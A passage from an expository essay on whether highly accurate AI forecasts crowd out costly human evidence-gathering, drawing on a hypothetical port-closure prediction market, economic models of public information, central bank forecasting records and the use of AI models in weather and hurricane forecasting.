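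Suppose that residents consider the trip one after another, and each one who goes trades on what they find. Without an AI, they keep making trips until the odds reach 32 to 1 in one direction, a probability of 97%, which takes about 14 trips on average. If an AI starts the market at 80%, the residents stop at the same odds and are also right 97% of the time, but they need only ten or eleven trips. If the port is going to stay open, they overturn that forecast 88% of the time. If the AI starts the market at 98%, nobody makes the trip, so they never overturn the forecast.

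An accurate AI therefore does the town little harm here. Its accuracy of 98% is better than the 97% the residents would have reached alone, and it saves them 14 afternoons. The worst case is an AI with 96% accuracy, which is just enough to stop the visits and leaves the town one percentage point less accurate. In the voting model, an AI could reduce the town's accuracy by more than 13 points.

This reassurance depends on the AI being well calibrated. Suppose the port closes only 85% of the time when the AI says 98%, but residents believe the 98%. They stay at home, and the town is right 85% of the time when it could have been right 97% of the time. Six pieces of evidence that the port will stay open would bring the price from 98% to 43%. They would cost $6 in total, but the first person to look would expect to lose 55 cents. If that person went anyway and found evidence against closing, the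 price would fall only to 96%, and the second person would also expect to lose money. The third trip would be worth its cost only if the first two had both found evidence against closing.

The sponsor could make the first trip worthwhile by raising *b* from 100 to about 222. If the market opens at 50%, this raises the sponsor's maximum loss from $69 to $154. Nearly all of the money would go to whoever entered the AI's forecast first, with an expected profit of $132. Opening the market at the AI's 98% would be better, because nobody would be paid for repeating the forecast. If the forecast is calibrated, all traders together could then expect to make at most about $22 from the sponsor. But if the port stays open, the sponsor could lose as much as $868.

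### Why prices cannot contain everything

Grossman and Stiglitz described the general problem in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out, people who spent money on research would earn nothing from it, so they would stop. Prices would then no longer reflect what research could reveal, and research would become profitable again.

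Grossman and Stiglitz's solution was a market in which prices reveal only part of what informed traders know. Other influences on the price, such as the importer's insurance purchases, hide the rest, so informed traders make just enough to cover their costs. They called this "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". The port market is in a similar state at 97%, where residents leave the remaining 3% of doubt because removing it would cost more than they would earn.

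An AI that does research more cheaply than people do can push the price beyond that point. If it can learn everything that the residents could, nothing is lost when they stop doing research. But the nurse's patients and the reporter's union source may not appear in any of the AI's data. Some of the trips that become unprofitable may therefore be ones that the AI cannot replace, and the residents cannot know in advance which ones.

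### A free public forecast in the laboratory

Ruiz-Buforn, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues (2020) tested how a free forecast affects a market where people can also buy information, in *Overweighting of public information in financial markets*. Groups of about 15 students traded an asset that paid either 10 or nothing. During each three-minute market, they could buy private signals that were each right 80% of the time, for about eight euro cents per signal. Because one student's profit was another's loss, they should have neither bought signals nor traded, according to the no-trade argument, but they did plenty of both.

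In some markets, everyone also received a free public signal that was right 80% of the time. Students in these markets bought fewer private signals, an effect called crowding out. But in nearly every market, they still bought enough for someone who could see all the signals to work out what the asset would pay. Prices were less accurate even so. By the end of trading, they had moved about 70% of the way to the asset's true value in markets with a public signal, compared with about 90% in markets without one.

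In another treatment, students again all received the same free signal, but they did not know that the others had it. They bought even fewer private signals than in the public-signal markets, yet prices were about as accurate as with no free signal. So the public signal made prices less accurate mainly because students knew that everyone else had seen it. They seem to have traded on what they expected the others to pay, and the public signal was the best clue to that. A public signal that was right only 70% of the time did less harm.

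The public signal in this experiment was no better than a single private one, so the results apply to a dominant AI only by analogy. Giving too much weight to a forecast that is nearly always right would usually bring the price closer to the truth. But when the AI is wrong, overweighting its forecast could keep the price close to that forecast even after several residents had been to the docks.

Other experiments also suggest that prices do not readily absorb private information. Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, found that prices in their experimental markets absorbed less than half of it, and concluded that financial prices may be very far from reflecting everything traders know. Shachat and Srinivasan (2022), in *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, report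 markets whose prices were uncorrelated with what the assets were worth. These prices were stable, so they would have looked trustworthy to an outsider.

### What trading algorithms did to stock prices

Computer algorithms have been very fast, well-equipped traders in stock markets for years. Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, used 54,879 quarterly observations of US stocks to measure how much information reached prices before companies announced it. That amount was 9% to 13% lower for each additional standard deviation of algorithmic trading, and the effect appeared up to a month before the announcement. A likely reason is that algorithms detect an informed investor's orders and trade ahead of them, so the investor earns less from the research.

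Stocks that attract algorithms may differ in other ways, so a randomised experiment is useful. The US Securities and Exchange Commission ran a pilot that increased the tick size, the smallest step by which a price can move, for randomly chosen companies. Lee and Watts (2018) found in *Tick Size Tolls* that algorithmic trading in these companies fell, more people looked up their official filings before earnings announcements, and prices anticipated the next earnings surprise better. A larger tick also changes other things, including the cost of trading, but the result fits Weller's explanation.

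These algorithms differ from the AI in the port example because their advantage is mostly speed and they do not publish what they know. They are more like the dealer's secret AI users. The lost information also concerned earnings that companies were about to announce anyway, so the public still learned it, somewhat later. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that trading early on such facts can earn a private profit while doing society little good. The clerk's containers are partly like this. Everyone will know next week whether the port has closed, so the value of an early warning depends on what the town can do in that week.

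Galanis cites an established literature finding that algorithmic trading improves liquidity and gets information into prices faster. This is compatible with Weller's result, because a market can absorb existing facts faster while people discover fewer new ones.

Theory leaves the net effect open. In *Data abundance and asset price informativeness* (2018), Dugast and Foucault studied investors who can get a rough signal early or a precise one later. When the rough signal becomes cheaper, the price is more likely to reflect it before the precise one arrives. The precise signal is then less profitable, so demand for it falls, and prices can end up less informative. Dugast and Foucault were more optimistic in *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (2025). In that model, investors search data for predictors and keep those that are precise enough. More data makes the best predictors better.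 It can also make investors search less hard, but prices always become more informative overall.

The models differ in what the new technology does. An AI that supplies a quick forecast before anyone has been to the docks is closer to the rough signal of 2018. An AI that helps people find better evidence is closer to the 2025 model. The same system could do both, perhaps on different questions. *Does Big Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* describes such a split among stock analysts, where cheaper short-term data improves their short-term forecasts but may worsen their long-term ones by shifting their effort toward the short term. *Where Has All the Big Data Gone?* warns that the financial sector's data processing might not make the prices of the vast majority of firms more efficient.

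### Language models and the value of reading the news

More recently, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, gave GPT-4 headlines about 4,123 US companies and asked whether each was good or bad for the share price. The headlines dated from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended. GPT-4 predicted the market's first reaction well, and prices then tended to drift in the same direction for another day or two. Buying shares after good news and betting against them after bad news earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs.

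The strategy became less profitable over time. Its Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by how much returns fluctuate, was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang see this as suggestive evidence that traders adopted language models and that prices came to reflect news faster. The timing only partly supports this explanation, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and its users can hardly account for the largest fall, between 2021 and 2022.

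By 2026 there seems to have been little left to earn this way from large companies. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) had several AI models read news about S&P 500 companies from January to July 2026, with the companies' names removed. They settled on their analysis before looking at the prices. The commercial models' readings had a small positive correlation, about 0.075, with price moves between the previous close and the market's opening, but almost none with moves later in the day, so the opening price already reflected the news. A model the team had trained for the task had a correlation of 0.065 in late 2025 but only 0.020 in the blinded test. None of the strategies they had specified in advance made a convincing profit after costs.

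The commercial models could pick out the disguised company from four candidates 62% to 74% of the time. They were also all released after the test period, so they may have memorized some of the price moves. If they did, their failure to predict what happened after the opening is more striking.

Both results concern published news, which a market with many capable readers should absorb quickly. They don't show that people have stopped finding things out, but they suggest that human traders can no longer earn much by only interpreting public information. Any remaining profit would have to come from facts the machines don't have, such as what residents in the port market learn by going to the docks.

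### Paying for evidence directly

*The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should redesign markets for AI traders, including how those markets pay for information. One proposal is to reward each piece of evidence for what it adds, considering what it cost and whether it duplicates something already known. Several copies of one AI that agree would count as a single source.

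The test simulated markets on whether certain datasets would be released within twelve days. Each simulated world had up to 60 contracts, with about three independent sources of evidence per contract. Other outlets repeated each source about twice, which added no information. A monitor looked for evidence and published it, and traders used a logarithmic scoring rule. In one version the monitor earned money for every report, and in the other it earned money only for new, independent evidence.

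When the monitor was paid per report, repeats filled the record and used up the time of the reviewers who decided how each contract should pay out. The reviewers wrongly settled an average of 2.22 contracts per world, compared with 0.80 when the monitor was paid only for new evidence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the high number of repeats was largely built into the simulation.

The benefit to the market as a whole was much smaller. The overall score, which adds up improvements in price accuracy and subtracts half a point for each wrong settlement, rose only from 2.62 to 2.71. Fewer wrong settlements alone should have added about 0.7, so the price-accuracy part of the score must have fallen by about 0.6. The headline improvement of 79% came from tuning all of the market's functions together, and especially from a rule that processed orders in batches so that fast traders could not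 get ahead of slow ones.

Chen and colleagues also ran six worlds in which two Claude models read the news, the stronger Sonnet and the weaker Haiku 4.5. Repeated reports hardly affected either model's accuracy, but the way the monitor was paid changed who profited. When the monitor earned money for new evidence, people represented by Sonnet earned 12.5 units more per episode than those represented by Haiku. When it earned money per report, the gap was only 2.9 units, which was smaller than the margin of error. Chen and colleagues could not explain the difference, and they treat these six worlds as a pilot. The results suggest that paying for new evidence could widen the advantage of whoever has the better AI.

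No people took part, and Chen and colleagues chose all the parameters and generated the news from templates. They compared payment for new evidence with payment per report, but not with payment for accuracy, which traders received under the scoring rule in both versions.

In the port example, at a price of 98%, a direct payment of 55 cents would make a trip to the docks worthwhile, while raising *b* enough to do the same could cost the sponsor far more. But a sponsor who pays for evidence directly has to check whether the resident really went to the docks and whether the AI already knew what was there. With a scoring rule, nobody has to check what the resident saw, because people who invent signals lose money on average.

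## Central bank forecasts and the private forecasters who read them

Central banks are probably the closest thing so far to a dominant forecaster that a whole economy watches. The US Federal Reserve has a large staff of economists who forecast inflation and growth before each meeting on interest rates. For decades, their inflation forecasts were so good that anyone who had seen them could have ignored the private ones. Economists have debated whether people give too much weight to what central banks publish, and whether a better public forecast can leave people worse informed.

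### A forecaster whose rivals added almost nothing

In *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, Romer and Romer (2000) compared the Fed staff's inflation forecasts with those of commercial forecasters. The staff forecasts in the 1996 version of their study covered 1965 to 1991. The Fed kept each forecast secret for five years, so the commercial forecasters could not copy it.

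Romer and Romer tested whether a commercial forecaster would have gained from seeing the Fed's forecast. Suppose the Fed forecast 5% inflation and a commercial firm forecast 4%. Inflation in such cases should average 4% if the Fed's staff knew nothing extra, and 5% if the firm knew nothing extra. For forecasts beyond the current quarter, inflation typically differed from the commercial forecast by 1 to 1.5 times the gap between the two, in the direction of the Fed's forecast. They concluded that someone with both forecasts should "discard the commercial forecast".

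Commercial forecasters could still learn something about the Fed's secret forecasts from its interest rate decisions. When the Fed raised its target rate by one percentage point, its staff's inflation forecast for the coming year was about a quarter of a point above the commercial ones, although this estimate was imprecise. Commercial forecasters responded by raising their own forecasts by 0.1 to 0.2 points. A rate rise should lower inflation, so they seem to have inferred that the Fed had bad news about inflation.

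### How the lead shrank

D'Agostino and Whelan (2008), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, extended the comparison to 2001. They used the median of a survey of professional forecasters as the private forecast and estimated how much weight each forecast should get in the best combination of the two.

| Inflation forecast | Period | Weight on the Fed | Weight on private forecasters |
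|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 1974–1991 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Current quarter | 1992–2001 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| One year ahead | 1974–1991 | 1.57 | −0.53 |
| One year ahead | 1992–2001 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

The Fed kept its advantage for the current quarter, but a year ahead neither of the later weights was statistically distinguishable from zero. The Fed's average squared error at that horizon was still about a third smaller than the private forecasters'. Both results can hold if private forecasts were consistently too high or too low, because the regression corrects for a constant bias, while the squared error includes it.

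*Has the Information Channel of Monetary Policy Disappeared?* (Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan, 2023) used forecasts from 1984 to 2015 and found that the short-range lead eventually disappeared too. The latest comparison, the Dallas Fed's *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises* (2026), examines forecasts of consumer price inflation over four quarters. It reports that the staff's advantage weakened before the pandemic but survived when inflation came in lower than expected.

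Romer and Romer credited the Fed's lead to the resources it put into forecasting. D'Agostino and Whelan thought this could explain the Fed's lead in forecasting the current quarter, where having many specialists track strikes, taxes and monthly data should help. But the Fed still had its large staff when it lost its lead at longer horizons. They suggested that the staff had also known more about what the Fed was going to do, and that this advantage shrank as the Fed became more open. Consistent with this, Hoesch and colleagues found that the major changes in the Fed's lead coincided with changes in how it communicated. According to a VoxEU column on their work, the Fed's advantage in forecasting short-term interest rates declined from 2004, along with its short-range advantage on the economy.

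### Wanting to be right and to agree with others

A shop owner setting next year's prices wants to allow for inflation while staying close to competitors' prices. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) showed that people in this position give a public forecast more weight than its accuracy justifies, even if they are perfectly rational.

Suppose the central bank forecasts 2% inflation, and a shopkeeper's own evidence points to 4%. If the two are equally reliable, the best estimate is 3%. The shopkeeper doesn't know what evidence the other shops have, but expects it to average 3%. Since the others have also seen the 2% forecast, the shopkeeper expects their estimates to average 2.5%, and expects them to think everyone else's average 2.25%. Each further guess about what others believe is closer to the public forecast, because that is the only evidence everyone is sure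 to share.

In the model, *r* is the weight people put on matching others, between 0 and 1, and 1 − *r* is the weight they put on being right. The precision of a forecast is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If the public forecast *y* has precision α and each person's private signal *x* has precision β, each person chooses

[α*y* + (1 − *r*)β*x*] / [α + (1 − *r*)β].

Someone who cared only about being right would use the same formula without the factor 1 − *r*, and with equal precisions would give the public forecast half the weight. If *r* is 0.5, the shopkeeper gives it two-thirds of the weight and plans for 2.67% inflation. If *r* is 0.75, the shopkeeper gives it 80% and plans for 2.4%.

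Morris and Shin assumed that the benefits of matching others cancel out across society, because one person's gain is another's loss. What matters for welfare is then how far people's choices are from the truth. The average squared error is

[α + (1 − *r*)²β] / [α + (1 − *r*)β]².

A more precise public forecast normally reduces this error, but it also gets more weight, so people make more use of a forecast whose mistakes they all share. Differentiating the formula with respect to α shows that extra precision does harm only if

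α/β < (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*).

### Why a very accurate forecaster does no harm in this model

Many readers took the result as a warning against central bank openness. Svensson (2005), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, pointed out that the condition rarely holds. The right-hand side is positive only when people care more about matching others than about being right, and its maximum is 1/8, when *r* is 0.75. So even in the worst case, improving the public forecast does harm only if the forecast is less than one-eighth as precise as a single person's private signal. Svensson cited Romer and Romer's results as evidence that central banks' forecasts are far more precise than that.

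The table shows this worst case, with the precision of each private signal set to 1:

| Precision of public forecast | Weight it gets | Weight it deserves | Average squared error | Error with ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 33% | 11% | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 33% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 98% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

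A poor public forecast can be worse than none, but people are at least as well off with one that is at least half as precise as a private signal. A dominant forecaster would be near the bottom of the table. People still give its forecast too much weight, but it should get nearly all the weight anyway, so the excess does little harm.

In a 2006 reply, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions about the original model, but noted that it assumes the public forecast and people's private evidence have independent errors. They gave an example in which the same mistaken conventional wisdom affects both. The central bank can publish an estimate based on all its evidence, or leave out the part affected by the shared mistake. The full estimate is twice as precise, yet people's average squared error is 0.39 when the bank publishes it and 0.35 when it publishes the other, because the full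 estimate reinforces the mistake already in their private evidence.

The example assumes that the shared mistake is twice as large in the bank's affected evidence as in the private signals. Svensson thought it was more realistic to assume the mistake is the same size in both, in which case the full estimate has an error of only 0.20. If an AI has read the same news as its users, the relative size of the shared mistake could matter as much as the AI's overall accuracy.

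### Better individual forecasts, worse average

Svensson's argument is about each person's accuracy. Someone who wants to learn from the whole group may care more about the accuracy of its average forecast, which Morris and Shin considered as an alternative measure. As with the harbour authority's bulletin, averaging more people's forecasts does not remove an error in the public forecast.

Suppose 100 people with no wish to match others each have a private signal, and all of them see a public forecast ten times as precise as each signal. Each person rightly gives the forecast 91% of the weight, which lowers their individual squared error from 1 to 0.09 but raises the squared error of their average from 0.01 to 0.08. The average would be most accurate if they instead gave 91% of the weight to their private signals, but then each person's own forecast would be much worse.

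An analyst who knows the public forecast and its weight could still recover the private evidence from the average, but rounding can hide it here too. If the private evidence averages 0.5 percentage points above the public forecast, the average of the 100 forecasts is less than 0.05 points above that forecast. A survey that reports its average to one decimal place could lose that difference.

### When people learn from prices

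In Morris and Shin's model, the public forecast doesn't affect what evidence people have. Amador and Weill (2010) found in *Learning from Prices* that when people also learn from market prices, a public forecast can leave everyone more uncertain about the economy.

In their 2008 version of the model, households want to know how much goods will cost to produce. Higher prices may mean higher costs or just more money in circulation. Each household has some private evidence about both. The average price reveals the sum *m* + *A*θ, where *m* describes the money supply, θ describes the production cost, and *A* is the weight households give their private information. A household with a good idea of *m* can subtract it and learn about θ. The larger *A* is, the more clearly the price reflects the cost.

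When the central bank publishes a forecast of the cost, households sensibly give less weight to their private information. The price then reflects less of what they know, so each household learns less from it. This gives them reason to rely more heavily on the public forecast, which makes the price even less informative.

For example, let each household's direct evidence about the cost have precision 1 and its private evidence about the money supply have precision 16. Assume there is no other public information. If the central bank's forecast has precision *P*, the weight *A* must satisfy

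*A* = (1 + 16*A*²) / (1 + 16*A*² + *P*).

The denominator is the total precision of what a household knows about the cost. The household's own evidence contributes 1, the price contributes 16*A*², and the central bank contributes *P*.

| Precision of central bank forecast | Weight on private information | Precision gained from price | Total precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 16.0 | 17.0 |
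| 1 | 0.94 | 14.1 | 16.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 11.2 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 17.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 101.0 |

When a central bank publishes a forecast six times as precise as a household's own direct evidence, households end up knowing less than half as much as they did without it. Each household is still right to use the forecast. If one household alone ignored it, the price would be no more informative, so that household would be worse off.

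The harm also occurs under Svensson's benchmark, in which public information is as precise as private information. In this example, publishing equally precise forecasts of both the cost and the money supply would lower total precision from 17 to 10. Amador and Weill found that, in general, such a release does harm if private evidence about money is more than four times as precise as private evidence about the cost.

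A public forecast can do harm on balance only if people draw different conclusions from the same price because they know different things about the money supply. This condition limits how widely the result applies, but it holds for the clerk, who knows why shipping prices have moved and so can learn more from them than other residents can.

A precise enough forecast always helps, as the bottom of the table shows, but how precise it must be depends on the economy. For any imperfect forecast, there are economies in which people would have learned more from prices without it. Amador and Weill conclude that a central bank should publish either everything it knows or nothing. In this example, an AI that easily beat each individual but not the market would be harmful, while one that beat both by a wide margin would not. After an AI has been in use for a while, it could be hard to tell which kind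 it is, because the market price it is compared with would no longer contain the information people used to put into it.

### Whether private forecasts moved together and got worse

Private forecasts seem to have moved closer together. Morris and Shin (2005), in *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices*, cite survey evidence by Mankiw, Reis and Wolfers that people's inflation expectations had clustered more closely around the average. They also cite a study by Levin, Natalucci and Piger of five countries whose central banks had announced inflation targets: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Forecasts of inflation six to ten years ahead no longer responded to recent inflation in those countries, but still did in the United States and the euro area.

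Central banks usually consider stable expectations a success, because they make inflation easier to control. Morris and Shin worried that a central bank learns nothing about the economy from expectations that never move. The bank looks to markets and surveys for evidence, and if people only repeat the bank's view, it will see "merely its own reflection". An AI that reads market prices could have the same problem if traders follow its forecasts.

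The evidence on accuracy is less clear. As the Fed became more open, private forecasters got better at predicting its interest rate decisions and disagreed less about them, but their forecasts of growth and inflation did not improve in the same way. D'Agostino and Whelan's figures show how hard the trend is to interpret. They compared private inflation forecasts with a simple rule that predicts inflation will equal its average over the past four quarters. The squared error of private forecasts a year ahead was 38% below the rule's in 1974–1991 but 18% above it in 1992–2001. This change looks like the decline in private knowledge that Amador and Weill's model allows for.

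But the Fed's advantage over the rule also fell, from 62% to 24%, and private forecasters' squared error fell from about 4.0 to 1.1. Inflation had become calmer, and its remaining movements were harder to predict. For growth beyond the current quarter, neither the Fed nor the private forecasters did better than assuming average growth. These results don't show that the Fed's openness made private forecasters worse.

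It is also unclear how much private forecasters were following the Fed. Their growth forecasts tend to rise after an unexpected rate increase, but Hoesch and colleagues discuss an alternative explanation by Bauer and Swanson. Good economic news may lead the Fed to raise rates and forecasters to expect more growth, without either learning from the other. Romer and Romer had controlled for other news about inflation, but such controls can be incomplete. Hoesch and colleagues found that forecasters' reactions to the Fed had weakened in recent years, as the Fed's information advantage faded.

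Markets can react strongly to a number simply because everybody knows the central bank is watching it. The Fed had long published weekly estimates of the money supply, and in October 1979 it began to put much more emphasis on them when setting policy. Morris and Shin cite a study by Roley that measured how much the interest rate on three-month government debt moved in the hour and a half around each announcement. The variance of these movements was more than thirty times larger in the three years after the change than in the two years before. But the new policy also made the estimates more useful for predicting interest rates, so only part of the increase, if any, was overreaction. In laboratory versions of Morris and Shin's game, people give public information less weight than the theory predicts.

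The newest evidence concerns the "dot plot", a chart the Fed has published since 2012 that shows where its policymakers expect interest rates to go. According to *Anchored to the Dot Plot* (2026), these projections had smaller errors at many horizons than surveys of private forecasters, statistical models and several measures based on market prices. Private forecasters therefore had good reason to rely on them. But the Fed updates the projections only once a quarter, and a forecaster who still relies on them after they have gone out of date will give too little weight to newer evidence. An AI could avoid this particular problem by updating every hour, as long as the new evidence reached it.

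### A central bank controls part of what it forecasts

The dot plot's accuracy is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because the people making the projections also set the interest rate. Some of the Fed's old lead on inflation may also have come from inside knowledge, if its staff knew how much inflation policymakers would tolerate. An AI forecasting whether a port will close has no such knowledge unless its owner also influences the decision. Otherwise its accuracy would have to come from evidence and reasoning, so the Fed's record is a poor guide to how large an AI's lead could become or how long it would last.

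The Fed could also give away much of its advantage by explaining its plans. An AI company that publishes an 80% forecast may not reveal the evidence behind it, so private forecasters might copy the forecast for years without getting better at making their own.

Following a central bank's forecast can also have benefits beyond the information it provides. If businesses believe that inflation will be 2% and set prices and wages accordingly, they help the bank keep inflation near 2%. Some AI forecasts could similarly come true because people act on them, but believing that the port will close doesn't help a clerk who has seen evidence that it will stay open.

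## Weather forecasting after computer models overtook people

Unlike a central bank, a weather service cannot influence what it forecasts. Since the late 1950s, computers have done a growing share of its forecasting. Physics-based models calculate how temperature, pressure and wind will change across the atmosphere. Statistical formulas called model output statistics (MOS) then turn the results into forecasts for particular places. For decades, human forecasters have worked with computer forecasts that are usually more accurate than an unaided person's.

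### Snellman's warning

Snellman (1977), head of scientific services in the western region of the US National Weather Service, gave an early warning about this arrangement in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*. Snellman roughly estimated that automated guidance had become 10% to 20% better than forecasts people made without it, and that people could improve the guidance by about another 10%. Snellman feared that they would stop trying. A forecaster could accept the computer's output, "put this into words, and go home" without using any meteorological knowledge. Snellman called this "meteorological cancer" because it was slowly spreading.

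Forecasters had good reason to copy the guidance, because managers usually criticised those who departed from it and were wrong but seldom praised those who turned out to be right. Snellman also doubted that people who accepted the guidance on ordinary days could suddenly do better in a crisis, and compared them to athletes who never practise.

The evidence that forecasters were getting worse was thin. Chicago's forecasts had become slightly less accurate over six years and then recovered. National forecast maps had stopped improving after 1969, but Snellman acknowledged that the computer models might have stopped improving too. Cooley, Zbar and colleagues found in *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary April 1973 to March 1978* that local offices still beat the national guidance, though by a margin that generally shrank. The local forecasts were gradually improving,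 but the guidance was improving faster. None of these comparisons measured how well people could still forecast without the guidance.

In December 1975, Snellman's region tried to remedy this by ranking its offices every week according to how much their rain forecasts improved on the Brier score of the MOS forecasts. This rewarded forecasters for what they added, much as a market scoring rule pays traders for improving the price. That winter the region issued its best rain forecasts yet, and beyond the first forecast period its forecasters beat the guidance by more than ever before. This was a single winter with no comparison group, so other causes are possible. The San Francisco office came first, which Snellman attributed partly to satellite film loops its forecasters could watch at any time. They probably did well both because they tried harder and because they had evidence the guidance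 lacked.

### How people compared with the statistics

By 2003, the average of several MOS forecasts matched the professionals. In *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, Baars, Mass and Albright compared the two at 30 US locations from July to early November that year. The temperature rows below give the average error in degrees Fahrenheit, and the rain rows give Brier scores. Lower is better for both.

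| Forecast | Human forecasters | Average of four MOS forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime high, day 1 | 2.04 | 2.10 |
| Overnight low, day 2 | 2.26 | 2.10 |
| Daytime high, day 2 | 2.51 | 2.52 |
| Overnight low, day 3 | 2.60 | 2.43 |
| Rain, first 12-hour period | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| Rain, second period | 0.088 | 0.083 |
| Rain, third period | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| Rain, fourth period | 0.098 | 0.093 |
| Temperature, when it changed by 10°F or more in a day | 3.64 | 3.48 |

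The gaps are small, and the study covered mostly warm months. But people did no better on days of sharp temperature change, when one might expect experience to help most. Their forecasts also tended to be too warm or too cold at the same times as the statistical ones, though by slightly less. Baars and colleagues took this as a sign that forecasters relied heavily on MOS and corrected some of its known biases. If so, a human forecast that agreed with MOS was only weak evidence that MOS was right.

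People did better on some rare events. In Snellman's region, human forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the times when cloud at an airport came below 1,000 feet, compared with 11% for MOS. The Weather Service's standard scoring still gave the two sets of forecasts equal scores. Snellman thought it missed differences that mattered in practice, although the two percentages leave out false alarms.

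A later study suggests that people improve computer forecasts most when they have a strong reason to disagree with them. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues examined the changes that forecasters at this US national centre made to MOS temperature forecasts for four to seven days ahead. Small changes reduced the error by about 5%. Changes of at least 8°F were rare, but they were usually in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%. This is compatible with the 2003 results, because a sharp change in the weather does not necessarily mean that a forecaster knows something the model has missed.

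The centre's forecasters also beat individual physics models at predicting where at least an inch of rain would fall the next day. Their scores were 20% to 40% better than those of two US models over two decades, and 5% to 15% better than those of the leading European model from 2008 to 2012. But an automatic blend of many models, with their usual errors corrected, did about as well as the forecasters, even for three inches of rain, and was ready an hour earlier. For temperatures five to seven days ahead, a corrected set of European model runs beat the forecasters.

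Novak and colleagues cite the meteorologist Lance Bosart's concern that automation may erode forecasters' ability to recognise when to depart from the guidance. Their own data give some reason for optimism, because the forecasters' lead over the European model on heavy rain nearly doubled in five years. Working with a very good model had not stopped the forecasters from learning where it went wrong.

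### The AI models of 2025 and 2026

AI weather models learn from past weather how the atmosphere tends to develop, instead of solving the equations of physics. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now runs one operationally alongside its physics model. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes ECMWF's experimental AI forecasts, which reach six weeks ahead.

The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its real-time work in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the centre's official forecasts, which people write, with those of Google DeepMind's AI model and the physics models. Track errors below are the distances in nautical miles between the predicted and actual positions of a storm's centre, and strength errors are in knots of wind speed.

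| Forecast | Official | DeepMind | European physics model | US global physics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 1 day ahead | 31.1 | 26.4 | 37.8 | 46.0 |
| Atlantic track, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 102.7 | 128.6 |
| Atlantic track, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 174.5 | 362.3 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 1 day | 27.3 | 27.5 | 35.1 | 30.0 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 3 days | 52.6 | 45.3 | 71.0 | 78.2 |
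| Eastern Pacific track, 5 days | 111.9 | 87.3 | 136.1 | 159.1 |
| Atlantic strength, 1 day | 9.3 | 9.4 | 14.8 | 12.8 |
| Atlantic strength, 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 29.6 | 25.8 |
| Atlantic strength, 5 days | 20.4 | 21.9 | 35.3 | 32.2 |

Three days ahead in the Atlantic, the AI's track error was 35% smaller than the European physics model's and 18% smaller than the official forecast's. For storm strength, specialised hurricane models are a fairer comparison than the global ones, and their errors three days ahead were about 16 to 20 knots, still larger than the AI's. These figures come from one season, with only 59 Atlantic forecasts at five days.

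DeepMind's model increased its lead in forecasting storm tracks in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports figures from a former branch chief at the centre for the season up to 6 September. The model's track errors were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the official ones, and both were less accurate than an automatic blend that corrects each model's errors as the season goes on.

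An AI model can also do one task well and a closely related one badly. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model predicted hurricane tracks better than its physics model did, but the AI model's forecasts of hurricane strength were worse than assuming typical behaviour for a storm. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut this error by a factor of three when tested on the 2025 storms.

### What forecasters do now

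Official forecasters could see the AI's predicted tracks but were still less accurate than the AI in much of the table, so they were not simply copying it. This was sensible in the first season, when they had no long record to judge it by. They also deliberately give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth every six hours, and officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast need a forecast that moves only when the evidence has really changed. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the official track forecasts for 2023 to 2025 were more consistent than the leading models they examined.

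People also did well at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in a day. The official forecasts predicted more of these episodes than the models did, and scored better overall when false alarms were counted. But this comparison also covered 2023 to 2025, and DeepMind's model was available for only part of the last season, so it mainly shows that the official forecasts were better than older models.

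Hurricane Isaias in October 2026 shows how the work is now divided. Conventional models first forecast that the storm would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly forecast the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The official blend of models predicted the storm's strength better. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that forecasters at the centre combine the best models, keep the forecast steady and explain what hazards people should expect. They also give Google regular feedback on its model.

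Meteorologists told Meszaros that they were uneasy because they could not tell why the AI was right or wrong. Not knowing its reasons also makes it harder for them to add their own information to its forecast. A forecaster who notices something unusual in a satellite image may not know whether the AI has already accounted for it. The shipping clerk had the same problem with the rebooked containers.

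### How measurements enter the forecast
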